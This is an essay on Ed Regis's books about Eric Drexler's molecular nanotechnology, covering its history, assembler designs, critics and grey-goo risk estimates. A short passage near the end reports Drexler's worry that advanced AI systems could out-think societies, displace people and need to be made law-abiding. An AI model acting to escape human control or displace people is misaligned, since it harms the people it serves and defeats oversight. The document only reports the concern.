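# Ed Regis on Eric Drexler's nanotechnology in "Great Mambo Chicken" and "Nano"

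## Ed Regis, Eric Drexler and the people around them

Ed Regis is an American science writer and former philosophy professor. Two of his books tell the story of Eric Drexler, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who proposed that people could build molecule-sized machines and have them make almost any object by putting its atoms where a designer wanted them. Drexler is one of many visionaries in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) and the main character of *Nano* (1995). Both men called the proposal "nanotechnology", but that word has since come to cover nanoscale science, which includes almost any chemistry or materials work at the scale of billionths of a metre. Drexler's narrower idea of making large objects with vast numbers of molecule-sized machines is now usually called molecular manufacturing.

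### A philosopher at Los Alamos

Regis earned his doctorate at New York University and then taught philosophy at Howard University for fifteen years, according to *Ed Regis*, his page on the site of his publisher, Macmillan. He explained how he left teaching in a November 1990 interview with *Cryonics*, the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a Californian organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Henson (1992), in *Cryonics background material available*, reposted the interview to an internet discussion group along with two reviews from the same issue.

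It began with television. In the early 1980s Regis watched an episode of Carl Sagan's series *Cosmos* about a starship on a four-hundred-year voyage. Whole generations would live and die on board, and Regis, who specialised in ethics, wondered whether it could be moral to send them. He wrote a paper on the question, and the organisers of a conference at Los Alamos National Laboratory invited him to read it. At the same conference David Criswell gave a talk on taking the Sun apart, as a way of making it last longer. Regis was livid. He thought it "the stupidest idea I'd ever heard in my entire life" and could not see why taxpayers should support such work. Then Criswell sent him the paper, and the more Regis read, the more plausible it looked. He sold an article about it to *Omni*, a popular science magazine, which printed it almost unchanged. (It is probably the 1983 essay listed in Author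 Wars' *Mother Sun*.)

For *Great Mambo Chicken* he turned this experience into a rule. He wanted the most extreme ideas he could find, ones that sounded stupid at first, as long as none broke a known law of nature. He defined a crackpot as someone whose proposal breaks such a law, like the builder of a perpetual motion machine. His one exception was time travel into the past, which he refused to believe in even if physics permits it.

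The rule allows a great deal. A scheme can obey every law of physics and still cost too much, take a thousand years, or fail on some detail of chemistry that nobody has looked at yet. Regis had no test for these problems and didn't claim to have one. When his interviewer pressed him for dates, he said he had no basis for a guess, though he suspected that nanotechnology would take longer than Drexler thought. He also didn't want most of these things for himself. He called himself "a rather conventional, conservative guy", content with his body and his small farm in the mountains. But in Nanotechnology Now's *Ed Regis Interview December 2001* (2001), he admitted that he had once been a big fan of Extropianism, a movement for expanding human powers without limit.

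### *Great Mambo Chicken*

The people in the 1990 book include Bob Truax, who built the steam rocket in which Evel Knievel tried to jump the Snake River Canyon and who wanted to put a person into space privately. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, hoped to move human minds into machines. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, designed space colonies, and Robert Ettinger had started the cryonics movement. The book also covers Criswell and his plans for the Sun. Regis said these people shared a "fin-de-siècle hubristic mania", an end-of-century mania marked by the pride of someone who means to equal the gods. Steve Bridge, who reviewed the book for *Cryonics*, took the phrase as "a sort of compliment".

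Cryonics entered the book by accident, as Regis's proposal to his publisher did not mention it. On 7 January 1988 he was interviewing Truax at Truax's house when Truax remarked that he would like to have his head frozen one day. That same day the authorities took Mike Darwin of Alcor in for questioning, because an Alcor team had removed and frozen the head of a woman named Dora Kent. Regis read about it in the next morning's paper and decided he had to cover it. He organized the rest of the material around the Kent case. For his research, he subscribed to *Cryonics* for several years, went to Alcor's conferences, and met nearly everyone he wrote about except Knievel and a German rocket builder he could not trace.

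Nanotechnology comes into the story because cryonics damages tissue by freezing it, and nobody knows how to repair the damage. Drexler's machines would be smaller than cells, so a swarm of them could in theory enter a frozen body and repair it cell by cell. For people who had paid to freeze only their heads, one of Regis's sources said the machines would grow a new body from the neck: "You drop the head into a bucket of nanomachinery". Drexler had already lectured on the connection at a life extension festival in May 1985, in a talk published as *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985). He insisted there that he had not started from a wish for endless life, but had asked as an engineer what would become possible and found that cell repair was one of the answers.

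Reviewers liked the book mostly for its tone. Rheingold, in *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition*, compared Regis to an anthropologist on an expedition, "often funny but never condescending to his subjects". The cryonicists were delighted. Their praise is good evidence that Regis reported them accurately, but weak evidence that he judged them well, since Darwin, who co-wrote one of the *Cryonics* reviews, appears in the book. A reader in the discussion group where Henson reposted those reviews had recommended it as a *sceptical* account of cryonics. The book leaves room for both readings. Two decades later, The New Atlantis found only a few pages of serious criticism in it.

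In Reason's *Weird Science*, Charles Oliver agreed that the book was very funny and that many of its subjects had solid credentials. But he objected that they talked at length about what one could do with tiny robots and hardly at all about how to get any. "But where are the robots supposed to come from?" he asked. Regis's rule for choosing subjects could not answer that, because its only test was whether nature forbids a thing.

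### Drexler's path to *Nanosystems*

The robots are assemblers, programmable molecule-sized machines that build objects by placing molecules one at a time. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, published in the *Whole Earth Review*, described an assembler as no more than a few hundred atoms across, with a computer and a robotic arm. One assembler would be slow to build anything bigger than a fly speck, so the scheme relies on assemblers copying themselves until there are billions. Drexler, replying in the same issue, admitted that "atom by atom" was a simplification. The arm would generally position a small reactive group of atoms at the workpiece, to within about a tenth of a nanometre, and the reaction would add one or several atoms.

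Drexler came to nanotechnology through an interest in space colonies. In 1972 a group at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*, whose computer models predicted economic and ecological collapse by the middle of the twenty-first century. Turney (2013), in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, explains that there seemed to be two ways to escape this at the time, either leaving the planet or finding some radically new technology on Earth. O'Neill was working on the first, and Drexler wrote in his 1973 application to MIT that he wanted to study space colonies. By the end of the decade he had turned to the second.

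Drexler had the idea of molecular machinery in 1977, when he was a student at MIT. The Kirkus Reviews notice of *Nano*, which found the book readable but called it cheerleading, puts the idea in the early 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the application. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, one of his early ideas was a "meat machine", a box for the home that would rearrange dirt into steak. In 1979, while looking up references for a paper, he came across a mention of a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman on controlling matter at the scale of atoms. The paper, "Molecular Engineering", appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981 and cites Feynman in its opening sentence.

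His book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*, followed in 1986. That year he went to Stanford as a visiting scholar, and in the spring of 1988, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler*, he taught the first formal course in nanotechnology there. He received a doctorate from MIT in 1991 and published *Nanosystems*, the technical version of his case, in 1992, six years after the popular book. Most people who had an opinion about Drexler in 1990 had therefore formed it from *Engines of Creation*, his lectures or a magazine.

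### The circle

Christine Peterson, Drexler's wife, founded the Foresight Institute with him in 1986. They assumed nanotechnology was coming and wanted the institute to organise discussion of its effects on society. Foresight Institute's *1989* describes the group's first conference, which Peterson organised. In October 1989, 150 invited participants met in a Palo Alto hotel, because an earthquake ten days earlier had forced the meeting out of Stanford. They included protein designers and physicists from DuPont, IBM and Bell Labs, as well as speakers on economics, secrecy and life extension.

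Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, recruited speakers and sponsors for that meeting and gave a talk on how to control machines that copy themselves. He later became a director of both Foresight and Alcor. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reports that the cryonics connection hurt Foresight's standing with mainstream researchers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was Drexler's mentor at MIT. Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and advised Foresight.

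Keith Henson, who reposted the Regis interview, helped found the L5 Society, a club for space colonisation in Tucson, Arizona. Drexler visited him there in the 1970s to do research. Henson then took up nanotechnology, lectured on it at a Los Alamos workshop on artificial life in 1987, and joined the cryonicists before the Dora Kent affair. He appears so often in *Great Mambo Chicken* that Darwin and his co-reviewer suggested renaming it after him.

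Drexler founded the Nanotechnology Study Group at MIT. Garfinkel, who came across it as a student, gives an unkind but first-hand description. The members handed out drawings of gears and bearings made of atoms, yet they were computer scientists, with no chemists or physicists. They did not much care whether a particular drawing would work, since they assumed that if it didn't, another would. They wanted to discuss what such machines would do to medicine, industry and war. Drexler explained the group's makeup by saying that chemists study what exists, whereas computer scientists, despite the name, are engineers and are used to technological revolutions. He had a point, but the people best able to find mistakes in the designs were mostly outside the group.

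Garfinkel took the designs to two of MIT's chemistry professors. Robert Silby objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid mechanical parts, when they actually vibrate and bend. Rick Danheiser said that some structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer "can't possibly exist", and that this was a pity because people saw them and dismissed everything else. But he also thought the enthusiasts were doing chemistry a great service by making it glamorous. Drexler then telephoned Danheiser, and wrote that Danheiser now agreed a disputed ring of atoms could be stable if the machine around it kept other molecules away. The published exchange includes only Drexler's account of the call, and Garfinkel was not persuaded.

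### How much did Feynman matter?

The usual history of nanotechnology starts on 29 December 1959, when Feynman gave "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" at the California Institute of Technology. He talked about arranging atoms one by one and about a billion tiny factories working at once. Several times he said that he didn't know how to do something, only that no law of physics ruled it out, which anticipated Regis's rule by thirty years. Foresight Institute's *Part I* presents *Engines of Creation* as an elaboration of Feynman's concept, and Drexler wrote in 2004 that Feynman's vision "launched the global nanotechnology race".

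To test the influence of Feynman's talk, the anthropologist Christopher Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, counted how often scientific papers had cited it. He found three citations in the 1960s and four in the 1970s, and the yearly count did not reach ten until 1992. He also wrote to scientists who had invented or used the instruments that made nanoscale science possible, such as the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose very fine tip can image single atoms on a surface and move them. The microscope's inventors, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, had not read Feynman when they built it. Don Eigler, who used one to spell "IBM" in xenon atoms, had read the talk years before and forgotten it; he said it had no influence on the technical side of his work. Four other prominent researchers also denied any influence. When asked whether any scientist had entered the field because of the talk,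 Feynman's son Carl answered, "I don't think so, except for Drexler."

Drexler's own 1981 paper did little better at first, never drawing more than five citations in a year during the 1980s. Rohrer and Eigler were scathing about him. But Toumey found that the protein designer Carl Pabo called the paper a key source of his motivation, and Toumey credits Drexler with much of the rediscovery of Feynman. Scientists built the instruments without Feynman's influence, and Drexler and others later cast him as the field's founder.

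Citation counts can be incomplete. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey, 2008), the longer version of the study, notes that the 1979 *Physics Today* article that led Drexler to Feynman does not appear in the citation indexes. Michael Roukes, a Caltech physicist, has written that Feynman's talk profoundly inspired two decades of his research, and there may be others like him who never cited it. For the microscopes, though, the inventors' own testimony is hard to dismiss.

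*Nano* looks rather reliable here. Toumey cites it by page for the reaction of Feynman's audience, for a party in 1981 where Drexler and Feynman met, and for Drexler having begun to work out his ideas before he heard of Feynman's talk. So Regis did not portray Drexler as a disciple who set out to carry out Feynman's plan. The claim that Drexler's ideas came first presumably goes back to Drexler himself, but Carl Feynman remembered hearing at MIT in January 1980 that Drexler knew of the talk, which fits Drexler having discovered it late in 1979. Toumey did find one omission. Regis knew that Feynman had returned to the subject in lectures in 1983 and 1984, but apparently not that a journal had printed the 1983 lecture. James Gleick, in his well-known biography of Feynman, wrote that Feynman never returned to the subject.

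Another source of the word is Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer who used "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining. Foresight Institute's *A Short History of Nanotechnology* lists his paper ahead of Drexler's work. In his reply to Garfinkel, Drexler claimed only that, as far as he could tell, he had brought the term into general use.

In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian W. Patrick McCray pairs Drexler with O'Neill rather than treating him as a lone founder. He calls both men "visioneers", people who imagine a technological future and then do design studies and start projects to bring it closer. The term helps to explain why Drexler was hard to class as either a prophet or a chemist, since he supported his ideas with many calculations but few experiments. It also accounts for the company he kept. *California's Visioneers* (McCray 2012) treats space colonies, nanotechnology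 and life extension as products of one Californian scene, supported by private institutes and high-tech money. Regis had been interviewing largely the same people in the late 1980s. Turney doubts that "visioneer" names a new kind of person, since O'Neill's and Drexler's careers differ a good deal and it is easy to think of other candidates.

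## How assemblers were supposed to work, and the case "Nano" made for them

Regis used Drexler's meat machine to explain what an assembler would do, describing it at length in his adaptation of *Nano* for Reason. The machine would be about the size and shape of a microwave oven. Its owner would shovel in grass clippings, tree leaves or old bicycle tyres, set the controls and get a piece of fresh beef two hours later. For readers who found this absurd, Regis pointed out that a cow also turns grass, air and water into beef.

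Regis describes the inside of the box as a literal factory. Sorting mills separate the molecules. Tiny pallets carry them along tracks, among rollers, gears and vacuum pumps, to the assembler arms. Each arm takes a molecule off its pallet, brings it to the meat under construction, forces it into position and goes back for the next one. Billions of arms work side by side, and each makes millions of trips a second.

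Billions of arms would be far too few. A billion arms making a million trips a second for two hours would place about 7 × 10¹⁸ molecules or atoms, and a 200-gram steak has around 2 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each trip added one atom, the arms would make less than a tenth of a milligram of beef. The error does little harm to the idea, though, because the arms are so small. At the size Drexler gave them in *Nanosystems*, enough arms for the job would fit into half a cubic centimetre, not counting whatever feeds, powers and cools them.

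Regis was vague about the sorting, but Drexler had explained it in his 1990 exchange with Garfinkel. Molecules drift in a liquid until they stick in binding sites that fit only one kind, as in proteins. Enzyme-like machinery then makes them into reactive tools with standard handles and loads the tools onto a conveyor belt. The right tool always reaches the arm at the same place, so the arm doesn't need to see. Drexler also said it would make no sense to use general-purpose assemblers for bulk production. The assemblers would instead build specialised production lines to make the goods. A meat machine on his plan might therefore contain few assemblers or none.

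### Mechanosynthesis

The arm would perform mechanosynthesis, which means causing a chemical reaction at a chosen spot by mechanically holding the reacting molecules in position. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid, where they collide in every possible orientation. That works well if only one spot on a molecule can react. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface and a chemist who wants to replace only "the one five up and three across from the bump on the front". Stirring in another chemical will seldom do that. An arm could in principle bring the new molecule to that one atom and keep it away from the other ninety-nine.

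For this to work, the tip has to be within a fraction of an atom's width of the right place, and the reactive molecule has to face the right way. The arm may also have to push, because Drexler wanted its force to supply the energy for reactions that don't happen easily. His stiff arm works in a vacuum to keep out stray reactive molecules. Finally, the molecule has to come off the tool. Garfinkel had raised this problem in 1990, arguing that a lone atom would readily stick to the arm and that removing it might take more energy than the machine had.

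Walch and Merkle worked through one such step in 1998, three years after *Nano*. In the Foresight Institute's summary, a tool brings a small, reactive carbon fragment to a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, and the fragment bonds to them with no energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one part of a double bond, and pulls to break the other part, leaving the carbon on the diamond. This is a plausible answer to Garfinkel, at least for this reaction, although Walch and Merkle calculated it and did not carry it out. Diamond is also about the easiest material to work on, because it is rigid. Meat is mostly water, so unless the machine built it frozen, the half-finished steak would move while the arm worked on it.

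### An arm of four million atoms

In *Nanotech*, an article for *Wired*, Platt (1993) described Drexler and Merkle designing a robot arm on a workstation at Xerox, using chemistry software to check that the arrangements of atoms were stable. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the arm is 100 nanometres long and 30 across, and has 49 parts and about four million atoms, not counting the base, the controls or the power supply. Drexler's 1986 sketch was much more modest. Freitas and Merkle note that the whole assembler in that sketch could have a million atoms, with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long.

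The arm is thick because it has to be stiff enough to limit how much heat shakes its tip. If a spring of stiffness *k* holds the tip, the tip's typical displacement in any one direction is √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre gives a typical displacement of about 0.013 nanometres. Suppose the arm makes a mistake whenever the tip strays by 0.1 nanometres, which is somewhat less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. That is nearly eight times the typical displacement, and the chance of the tip straying that far is a few in 10¹⁵.

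Drexler calculated an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ for making a fragment react with the chosen end of a carbon-carbon double bond. The rough estimate above shows how the rate can be so low, but it depends heavily on stiffness. Halving the stiffness in that estimate raises the chance of a mistake to about one in fifty million. This is why Drexler saw proteins, which are floppy, only as a first stage. He expected engineers to use protein machines to build better machines out of tougher materials. The estimate also covers only the position of the tip, and a wrongly loaded tool or an unexpected side reaction would add more errors.

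The arm needs a detailed sequence of control signals, and Freitas and Merkle suggest that these could come from outside as sound, electricity or chemicals.

Nobody knew how to build the first assembler arm. In 1990 Drexler told Garfinkel that chemists regard a structure of a hundred atoms as large and complex, while an assembler arm would probably have around a million. For the first arm, all those atoms would have to be put in place without an existing arm to do it. Platt wrote that sceptical chemists, whom he didn't name, had to admit the simulated bearings and gears would work if someone could push the particles into place, but doing that is most of the problem.

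### Why Regis thought assemblers were coming

In the *Reason* adaptation, Regis credited Drexler with "an entire argument, a proof" that the revolution was hard to avoid. It has three premises:

1. Many routes lead to assemblers. Researchers could design proteins that fold up into machine parts, place atoms with microscope tips, or make molecules that fit together by themselves.
2. Every step on every route pays for itself, so people will take the steps whether or not they believe in Drexler's goal.
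3. Once molecular manufacturing is within reach, the prize will be too attractive to refuse.

This comes from *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler wrote that each step would bring "immediate rewards" and that the race would go on unless worldwide destruction or worldwide controls stopped it.

The argument is fairly good as an argument about motives. If assemblers are possible and the routes lead to them, nobody has to plan the whole project. But it assumes that assemblers are possible, and having three routes doesn't help if none of them reaches assemblers. The second premise can count against the conclusion, because a chemist who earns money from a new drug has a good reason to make another, but no particular reason to take the next step towards a robot arm. The third premise gives a reason to take that step, but only when the goal is already close.

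The three premises rest on a simpler idea. Regis wrote that an object's properties depend on how its atoms are arranged, so anyone who could control the arrangement could control every physical property. Faulders (1995) rejected this in a short review of *Nano*, arguing that rearranging a mineral's atoms will not make it move by itself, just as rearranging pencils does not make staplers. That is a poor objection, since animals move by themselves and also consist of ordinary atoms. The weak point is the word "control", because a stable arrangement can exist without any series of reactions that leads to it. Drexler partly conceded this in a passage of *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle quote, where he says that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

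Regis supported the first premise with several recent laboratory results, two of which concern proteins. Living things build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, and researchers had found ways to add "unnatural" ones. In 1993 chemists at Berkeley made oligocarbamates, chains that resemble proteins but use a slightly different, stiffer material, and they soon had a library of 256. Both results are relevant to the protein route because they give a designer more parts to choose from, and Drexler needed stiff parts. But new kinds of link do not solve what Drexler had described in 1986 as the hard problem, which was designing a chain that folds into the right shape.

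Buckytubes, tiny pipes of carbon, are more directly relevant to an assembler. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who admired Drexler at the time and later became his best-known critic, wanted to use them as "nanofingers" on a scanning tunnelling microscope. He hoped to grip things between two of them, as if with chopsticks. "We have no way right now of picking something up", he told Regis. Platt had found a graduate student in Arizona, Mark Voelker, who had already built a microscope with two tips, but the second tip was for detecting electrical signals, not gripping.

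The "artificial atom" has no bearing on assemblers. Raymond Ashoori, a physicist at AT&T Bell Labs, had confined electrons in a small region of a gallium arsenide crystal and could set their number anywhere from zero to 60. The result behaves like an atom in some ways, but it has no nucleus and is part of the crystal, so no arm could pick it up and build with it. Regis used it mainly to make Drexler look moderate, since Drexler only wanted to rearrange existing atoms while physicists were making their own.

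Peter Atkins, a physical chemist at Oxford, objected to other evidence in the book on similar grounds. His review, Times Higher Education's *Drexler* (1995), points out that Regis cited a molecular "railway" that chemists had made by an entirely different procedure, and the atomic force microscope, which works on entirely different principles. Atkins was right. Researchers were getting better at handling very small things in several unrelated ways, and Regis presented these advances as progress toward one machine.

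### The physical objections

Some scientists quoted in the *Reason* adaptation dismissed the idea. Kurt Mislow, a Princeton chemist, called it "basic hand-waving stuff". Calvin Quate of Stanford, who had helped to invent the atomic force microscope, thought Drexler was "too far out". Regis also listed physical objections. Under the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, nobody can fix a particle's position exactly, so a machine might be unable to hold an atom in place. Molecules never stop moving, which seems to make them useless as machine parts. And radiation or friction might wreck any machine that overcame the first two problems.

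In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had refuted the objection about uncertainty. He pointed out that an electron's position is fuzzy, but an atom's heavy nucleus gives the whole atom a fairly definite position. If atoms didn't stay put reasonably well, there would be no molecules.

Drexler answered objections about heat and radiation by pointing to living cells. Some of the machinery that copies DNA makes less than one mistake in 10¹¹ operations, partly because it checks for errors, and cells survive radiation by repairing or replacing damaged parts. Bacteria also have a rotary motor, which Platt describes as a quarter of the size of the planned arm and turning at about 15,000 revolutions per minute, so friction does not stop parts this small from moving. In 1986 Drexler had proposed mounting moving parts on a single chemical bond, but by 1990 he had conceded to Garfinkel that such bonds were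 too weak and elastic to carry gears.

Cells are only weak evidence that Drexler's stiff machines would work in a vacuum. Richard Jones, a physicist, accepts in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that cells show working machines of this size to be possible in principle, and says the open question is how to make them in practice. The machines in cells are soft, work in water, and depend on random jostling to bring molecules together, as Jones emphasizes in his book *Soft Machines*. According to the review in American Scientist, he chides Drexler's kind of nanotechnology for ignoring that random motion. "Ignoring" seems unfair, since much of the arm's design is meant to resist it. But Drexler did want to suppress the motion that cells exploit, and he admitted that assemblers "will differ from anything found in cells".

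Regis also appealed to Feynman's 1959 talk, and asked why sceptics still called the idea science fiction after such an eminent physicist had found nothing in physics against it. One answer is that many of them were chemists whose objections were about chemistry, such as Danheiser's objection about the rings of atoms, and Feynman's remark didn't address those.

### What the xenon atoms showed

The best evidence Regis had was an experiment at IBM's laboratory in San Jose, California, in 1989. Lutz and Gross (2020), in *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms*, describe how Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer moved xenon atoms across a nickel surface with the sharp tungsten tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. They brought the tip close enough to pull an atom along, positioned the atom where they wanted it, then moved on to the next. After 22 hours they had spelled "IBM" with 35 atoms, in letters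 five nanometres tall.

The experiment showed that single atoms could be positioned. But Eigler and Schweizer worked in an extreme vacuum at 4 kelvin, about 269 degrees below zero Celsius, so they did not test whether a machine could do this at room temperature. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and only a weak force held the atoms to the surface, which made them easy to drag. Eigler and Schweizer did not chemically bond the atoms to one another or build upwards from the surface. Deseret News' *IBM builds its logo from the atoms up* reported in April 1990 that scientists did not yet know whether the technique would work on other kinds of atom. The technique was also slow, placing one atom every 38 minutes on average, while each arm in the meat machine would make millions of trips a second.

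Merkle admitted as much, telling Platt that using such a microscope to build with molecules "is like trying to build a wristwatch with a sharpened stick". Edward Wolf, who had run the National Nanofabrication Facility at Cornell University, was blunter: "we have no idea how to do 3-D assembly". Wolf also said he had not considered Drexler's work important enough to read, so he is a poor judge of the designs, though not of the state of the laboratories. Researchers did eventually make bonds with microscope tips. Lutz and Gross describe an experiment in 2000 in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a tip to carry out every step of a known chemical reaction on a surface.

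David Forrest, a materials engineer who supported Drexler, wrote to *Scientific American* to protest against a sceptical article. His letter is one of many such protests in *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* (1996). He ranked six technologies by how much control they give over the paths of atoms and molecules. Microscope tips came fifth, with "limited capabilities for complex structures", and assemblers came sixth. Only assemblers did not yet exist, he wrote. Chemists had not developed each method from the one before it, so the ranking does not show that assemblers were the next step. Ribosomes, the parts of cells that build proteins, are fourth on the list and are billions of years older than the rest.

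### The reviews

Reviewers in 1995 mostly agreed that Regis wrote well but disagreed about whether he had examined Drexler's case or only repeated it. Atkins called the book "uncritical hagiography" and Regis a kind of publicity agent. He complained above all of "cavalier chemistry". By his account, if a design needed an axle made from a highly reactive form of carbon, the proposed solution was simply to make the carbon less reactive, and if a structure wobbled, it was to strengthen the bonds. The review is mostly mockery and contains no calculations, so it does not refute *Nanosystems*, but its complaint resembles those that chemists at MIT had made five years earlier. Atkins thought some of the vision would come about, though he would be "greatly surprised" if it happened as the book described.

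Kirkus Reviews thought that Regis "all but canonizes Drexler" and made the doubters look like dinosaurs, but it also thought readers would finish the book expecting someone to build the machines. Publishers Weekly noted more mildly that he seemed more optimistic than the critics.

Two reviewers disagreed about how fairly the book treats those critics. Simon Bisson, in the science fiction journal *Vector*, thought it gave them a fair hearing and turned their points into a plea for more research. Hyde, in *Under The Microscope*, a review for a New Zealand science magazine, found that Regis often set them up as "at least partially-stuffed straw dummies". He also noticed that the book quotes recent experts who had declared gene therapy impossible. Judging by the *Reason* adaptation, Hyde was more accurate. The sceptics there deliver some memorable insults and raise the uncertainty principle,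 which is the easiest objection to answer. The adaptation leaves out the harder questions, such as how a tool lets go of its atom or how to build the first arm.

Cliff Lampe, who counted himself a believer, also saw the bias. He reviewed the book for the website Slashdot in 1999 and gave it eight out of ten. He compared the nanotechnologists to a cult with Drexler as its charismatic leader, and thought Regis was trying to win converts by telling a human story. One reader replied that the book "did more to alienate than to convince" people who were uncertain.

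"Nano" has lasted better as history. Around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's talk, Adam Keiper reread it and wrote in The New Atlantis that it was "still the only good narrative history of the origins of the idea of nanotechnology".

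## Grey goo, abundance and whether to prepare

Most critics of *Nano* doubted that anyone could build an assembler. Drexler worried about what would happen if someone did, since his assemblers were meant to copy themselves. According to Regis's adaptation in *Reason*, the physical risks kept Drexler quiet about the idea for three or four years after he had it.

When Drexler did describe the danger, in *Engines of Creation*, he called it grey goo. Replicators would escape control and consume living things to make more copies of themselves. He said they need not be grey or gooey, and that he chose the name to suggest that something able to wipe out life might be duller than a single species of crabgrass. He imagined artificial "plants" with inedible leaves that crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days.

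### Thirty-six doublings

The replicator in Drexler's worked example contains a billion atoms and handles a million atoms a second, so it needs 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself. Some bacteria reproduce about as fast. Each copy also starts building, so the number of replicators doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion (2³⁶), compared with 36 copies if only the original machine built them.

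Those 69 billion machines would weigh little more than a milligram, if their atoms are on average about as heavy as carbon. Growing at the same rate, they would reach a tonne after about 18 hours and outweigh the Earth after about 38. Drexler gave similar figures and added that the machines would use up their bottle of chemicals long before then.

The bottle example leaves most of its assumptions unstated. The bottle contains fuel and feedstock that the machines can use as is. For the doubling to continue, every copy must also work, find supplies without waiting and get rid of its heat. A replicator loose in a forest would first have to break down wood and leaves into usable feedstock.

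### What would slow it down

Robert Freitas, who later wrote a book on self-replicating machines with Merkle, estimated these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He used "ecophagy" to mean the eating of the living environment. He started with a more alarming machine than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

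Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need more than three weeks to spread around the planet from a single source. Ten thousand evenly spaced sources would cut that to about six hours. Distance would therefore slow a laboratory accident but hardly hinder a well-organised attack.

Food is another limit. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and also supplies energy, whereas ordinary rock contains almost no energy that a replicator could use. The goo would therefore consume life on the surface but not the rock beneath it. It might also run short of particular elements. The machine designs that Freitas examined contain so much sulphur that collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might find a way to use less.

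The tightest limit is heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. By the time they weighed 50 million tonnes, only a thousandth of one per cent of all living matter, doubling every 100 seconds would release about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is more than a quarter of the power the Earth receives from the Sun. If they continued at that rate, they would soon burn their own food. To hold the temperature steady, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before, so growth would no longer be exponential. Freitas calculated that replicators which warmed the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume all living matter. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

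This is a useful correction to "a matter of days", but it depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had calculated that very efficient chemistry might in theory release a thousandth as much heat, in which case the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the water in living things. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He also thought a machine able to consume every kind of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort to develop and was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

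His paper is less reassuring about deliberate release. Early detection helps only if someone is already monitoring and has a defence ready. The defences he had in mind would need nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's, and twenty months is a short time to develop that from nothing.

### Drexler's safeguards

Drexler had proposed several layers of protection in 1986. Developers could keep early replicators behind multiple walls or in laboratories in space. They could build in a counter that stops copying after a set number of generations, or make the machines depend on a synthetic "vitamin" not found in nature. To prevent evolution, each replicator could carry several copies of its instructions and correct any that differed. Drexler expected mutation to be less of a problem than in living things anyway, because a random change to a computer program usually just breaks it.

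The public would get limited assemblers, which could build only what their makers had programmed them to build. Researchers who needed more freedom would use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, each with a working space no wider than a human hair. If anyone broke in, a charge around that space would burn hot enough to destroy everything inside.

Drexler thought that the first group to build replicators could easily make its own safe. He worried more about theft, abuse and later groups building their own replicators. Secrecy would only delay those groups. Eventually the world would need "active shields", machines that hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. But a replicator is much easier to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so he expected a period of danger before the shields were ready.

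In the same chapter Drexler named advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a second danger. AI systems working together might out-think whole societies and displace people, so people would need to find ways to make the systems "law-abiding citizens". He also feared governments, since a state with replicators and capable AI could do without its population. Yet his case for reliable shields relied on AI, in the form of automated engineers working on the problem for a year, a million times faster than human ones. Doubts about whether people could control such systems are therefore also a reason to doubt the shields.

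### Too much of everything

Regis discusses grey goo openly in *Nano*. Bisson noted that the book raises the possibility of a "world eating swarm of rogue nanomachines", and Hyde also mentioned its treatment of the subject. Atkins wrote in his Times Higher Education review that it was too early to worry about assemblers "gone feral".

But Regis thought the social and psychological risks might be "far more serious" than the physical ones. If assemblers did all the work and made everything almost free, people might have nothing left to do. He put this to four well-known thinkers, and they disagreed.

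Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a University of Chicago psychologist who studied what makes people happy, expected "a very depressing state of affairs". He said people are happy when they overcome challenges and become bored and anxious without them, as often happens after retirement. They would "curl up and wither away" unless they found new kinds of achievement. The biologist Garrett Hardin expected trouble in the streets. He claimed that most of the people in the recent Los Angeles riots already had the necessities of life but lacked activity and an interest in living.

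Peter Kramer, the psychiatrist who wrote *Listening to Prozac*, could not imagine people going mad from abundance. Many rich people are productive, he said, and some retired people are very contented apart from ageing, which nanotechnology was supposed to cure. He would gladly have tested how enormous wealth affected his own work. The anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson thought people would make work for themselves. They keep golf scores and tend gardens because they want to achieve something, and when machines took over housework, standards of cleanliness went up.

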